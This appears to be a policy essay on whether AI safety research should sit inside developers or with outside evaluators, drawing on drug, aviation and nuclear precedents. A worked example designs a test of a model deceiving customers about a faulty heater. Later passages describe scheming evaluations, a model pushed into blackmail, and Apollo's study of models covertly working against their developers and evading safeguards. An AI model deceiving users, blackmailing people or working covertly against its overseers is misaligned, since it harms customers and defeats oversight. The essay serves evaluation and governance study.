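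Supporters of keeping safety research inside developers can answer that none of those leaks would be as bad as a leak of model weights, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, whereas a stolen trial record embarrasses a company. This risk justifies strict conditions on outside evaluators, such as having them use the model on the developer's own machines through a controlled interface. It is a weaker reason to refuse them access, since most of their work does not require their own copy of the model.

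The conditions do take up staff time, and *Expanding External Access* notes that the people who know how to set up such safeguards may be too busy to do it. It suggests that the benefits may still outweigh the burden, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. But a company may volunteer for an assessment because it is shallow and undemanding, so this is weak evidence that deep access is worth the burden.

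### The route from finding to fix

Chughtai points out that an outsider's work only affects a developer if someone there reads it, thinks it good enough to change course, and uses it. An insider has managers whose job includes persuading the right people. If powerful AI is only a few years away, outside research may also arrive too late.

Boeing's handling of the 737 rudder fault is the most favourable precedent. The company's own tests showed that the rudder could jam, and it took the result to the NTSB and paid to fix the aircraft. But at Babcock and Wilcox, Kelly's proposal had circulated for almost 17 months before the Three Mile Island meltdown, even though acting on it required only a letter to customers. Merck kept selling Vioxx for nearly four years after it published the VIGOR trial. By contrast, RECOVERY's university researchers drafted a plan, ran the trial and announced the result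 in under 100 days, and hospitals changed their treatment the same day.

So being close to the product speeds up a fix only when somebody with authority has to act on the finding. Chughtai concedes that researchers cannot always rely on their managers, and recalls that many safety-focused staff left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence in its leaders. The National Health Service could adopt RECOVERY's result without a drug company's consent, but an AI evaluator who finds a fault in a closed model can only report it. An outside finding will therefore be slow to produce a fix unless a regulator can require one or the company has already promised what it will do.

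### How others have used the precedents

In the United States, a government agency issues an aircraft's type certificate, but engineers on the manufacturer's payroll make many of the official findings that the aircraft is safe. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite the international rules on airworthiness and write that "aviation rejects manufacturer self-attestation", which is wrong about much of the work behind the certificate. They also cite drug-safety monitoring, where the company still does many of the studies after approval, and financial auditing, where the company being audited usually pays the auditor. They later warn that evaluators who depend on a developer for money will repeat its conflicts of interest, an objection that also applies to their auditing example.

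Williams and Scurrell's reasons for doubting internal evaluation are better than their examples. They argue that companies test to confirm that a product is ready, that testers imagine only the mistakes people like themselves would make, and that tests before release miss harms that build up later. The 737 MAX illustrates the second problem, though they don't use it. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would react about as fast as test pilots who knew what was coming. An AI company staffed by adult engineers may similarly misjudge how a lonely teenager will use a chatbot.

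Brundage and colleagues do use the MAX, and write that Boeing "self-certified 96% of the parts". That percentage is a poor measure of danger, because it counts a harmless bracket and a vital sensor equally. It also can't be compared directly with the share of certification plans the FAA delegated to Boeing, which was about 40 per cent at first and grew later. The same paper shows that not all safety regimes reject self-attestation. Under the European rules for the CE mark, makers of most products may declare their own compliance if they test to agreed standards, keep the documents and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design and the tests.

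According to *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, every mature safety-critical industry has faced "this exact question" and answered it the same way. But the question is whether companies that use AI need safety staff as well as those that build it. The essay's examples are good evidence that they do. Airlines must have their own safety managers, and since 2011 American regulators have expected banks to check the financial models they use, even when a vendor built them. The operators at Three Mile Island also needed to know more than their vendor told them.

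None of this settles whether university or government researchers should study the model itself. The author accepts that research on a model's internal workings needs access and computing power found mostly at the frontier companies. The industries also differ on who does the research. The NRC runs its own reactor research, the FDA mostly reviews other people's trials, and France recently merged its nuclear research institute into its regulator.

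*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties. The works on domestic safety regulation, which are closest to the question here, are relatively new and fairly optimistic. Critics of the analogy often object that AI is software, develops faster than nuclear technology and belongs mostly to private companies. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts, warn of mistakes or make bold proposals thinkable. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

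Hatz is right that a precedent need not be a template, but it is a useful warning only if the same mechanism exists in both places. Three Mile Island is a useful warning for AI companies only if their staff can also raise a danger that nobody has to resolve by a set date. OpenAI's account of the signals it missed before the Hugging Face breach suggests that this can happen. Hatz's sample also leans towards success, because she included only works that set out to draw lessons and left out those that made no recommendations. She also acknowledges that history offers no way to see what would have happened otherwise.

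People can also cite a method's reputation without using the method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI companies have begun to adopt them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the AI versions argue mostly from tests at release. In aerospace, the argument covers design decisions from the start of development to the end of the product's life, with tests as one part of it. If AI developers leave the rest out, the record of safety cases in other industries gives little reason to trust theirs.

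### Where the comparison breaks down

AI models change often, and nobody understands them well. The FAA can rely on a type certificate for years, and a pill keeps the same formula, but a developer can alter a model or its filters in a week. Such frequent changes favour research by people who work at the developer every day, whether they are employees or embedded evaluators. However, the poor understanding of models weakens the argument for keeping research inside developers because of their know-how. FAA designees earn trust because they can explain why a blade breaks, while AI developers often can't explain a model's behaviour that way.

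AI safety tests are also weaker than those for drugs and aircraft. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes drug trials and aviation as useful models, but notes that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about a clinical outcome or an airworthiness standard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to get results that apply much beyond the test setting. These problems limit outside evaluators as much as developers. They are a reason to have several groups design tests separately, because no single AI test is trusted the way doctors trust death counts.

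**Weights can be copied.** A copy costs almost nothing, so ten teams could test the same model at once, which nobody could do with LOFT. Giving access is therefore cheaper than in any of the older industries, but also more dangerous. Shakeel Hashim writes in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that users can easily remove the safeguards from a model with public weights, and that the developer cannot take the release back. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates, although its distributor withdrew it after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. These risks favour bringing evaluators to the model over sending the weights out.

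**AI has few developers and no mature regulator.** Having few developers makes outside checking easier, since one public body could know them all well. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies are more involved in concentrated industries. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety. Public bodies would handle the most sensitive model tests, and private firms would do many of the others.

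Drug and aircraft makers test their own products, but an agency can refuse to let those products be sold. These precedents therefore support in-house research under a regulator with that power. AI companies have no such regulator, which is the biggest problem with citing drugs or aircraft in favour of in-house AI safety research. AI's outside evaluators are mostly small non-profit groups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay for their work.

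**Safety research can also make a model more capable.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic counts it as safety research and acknowledges that it also produces economic value. The company also recognises that safety work could speed up the release of dangerous technology, a risk that testing a wing bracket doesn't carry.

This gives developers a legitimate reason to keep some results private, and outsiders who want everything published should accept it. But developers could also use it as an excuse to withhold results that are merely embarrassing, so someone else should be able to read what they withhold. Companies will pay for safety research that improves their products, so public money would do more good on questions with no commercial return, as it did in ALLHAT.

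### A worked example: "our model does not deceive users"

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a new model and researchers want to test it. They could have the model play a shop assistant selling a heater that the shop's notes describe as faulty, with instructions to sell as many as possible. They would count how often it tells customers that the heater has no known faults, both in these conversations and in control conversations with the same notes but no pressure to sell. A careless model should make this false statement about equally often in both, while a deceptive one should make it more often under pressure to sell.

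The control matters because people have already argued about tests like this. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute on scheming evaluations, which test whether a model will secretly misbehave. The institute's researchers criticised many of these evaluations for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers kept trying to make a model commit blackmail until it did. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would do it in ordinary use. The heater test could also be skewed, either by a developer who makes it too gentle or by an outsider who makes it too harsh to get headlines.

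If the model deceived nobody in 1,000 test conversations, its true rate of deception could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With a million similar conversations a day, that would be up to 3,000 deceived customers.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who sees the conversations | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The developer, which sends its plan to a regulator first | The developer and the regulator | The developer, which must often post a summary |
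| Nuclear power | The developer for its own case; the regulator for its checks | The developer for its own tests; the regulator for both | The regulator, for its own checks |
| Aviation | The developer, to meet the regulator's rules | The developer, including staff who judge the result for the regulator; the regulator on request | Mostly nobody, unless an accident leads to an inquiry |
| EPRI | A jointly funded institute, with advice from its members | The institute and its contractors; the regulator in joint projects | The institute, which may restrict the report |

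Under the drug arrangement, the developer could make its model look better by comparing it with an older, less honest one. But it could not hide a failed test from the regulator, whose staff could read every conversation. They might notice, for example, that the model never lied about the heater but changed the subject whenever a customer asked about it.

A nuclear-style regulator would write its own test scenarios and keep them secret so that the developer could not train the model to pass them. This protects best against claims that hold only in the developer's tests, but it also costs the most and would work badly if the agency had to promote AI as well, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

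Under the aviation arrangement, an employee of the developer would decide whether the evidence was good enough. That would be efficient for a minor update to a well-understood model. But, as happened at Boeing, the developer might describe a substantially new model as a small change, and an employee who had seen a worrying result might not pass it on.

The outcome under EPRI's arrangement would depend on its members. Hospitals and banks that buy AI models would want to find out about deception before their customers did. A shop that profits from a persuasive assistant might be less eager, and developers would be even less so.

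In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo will have training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI has flagged. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

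Apollo's question is similar to the one in the heater test, but not the same. A model that misleads a customer because a shop has told it to sell is not necessarily working covertly against anyone at OpenAI. Transluce would be more likely to notice that nobody had tested for this behavior.

The programme also shares a weakness with Boeing's unit, whose members had to raise concerns internally before taking them to the FAA. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards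 for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Whoever is right, an employee who knew the heater test had gone badly would now have more reason to hesitate before telling Apollo.
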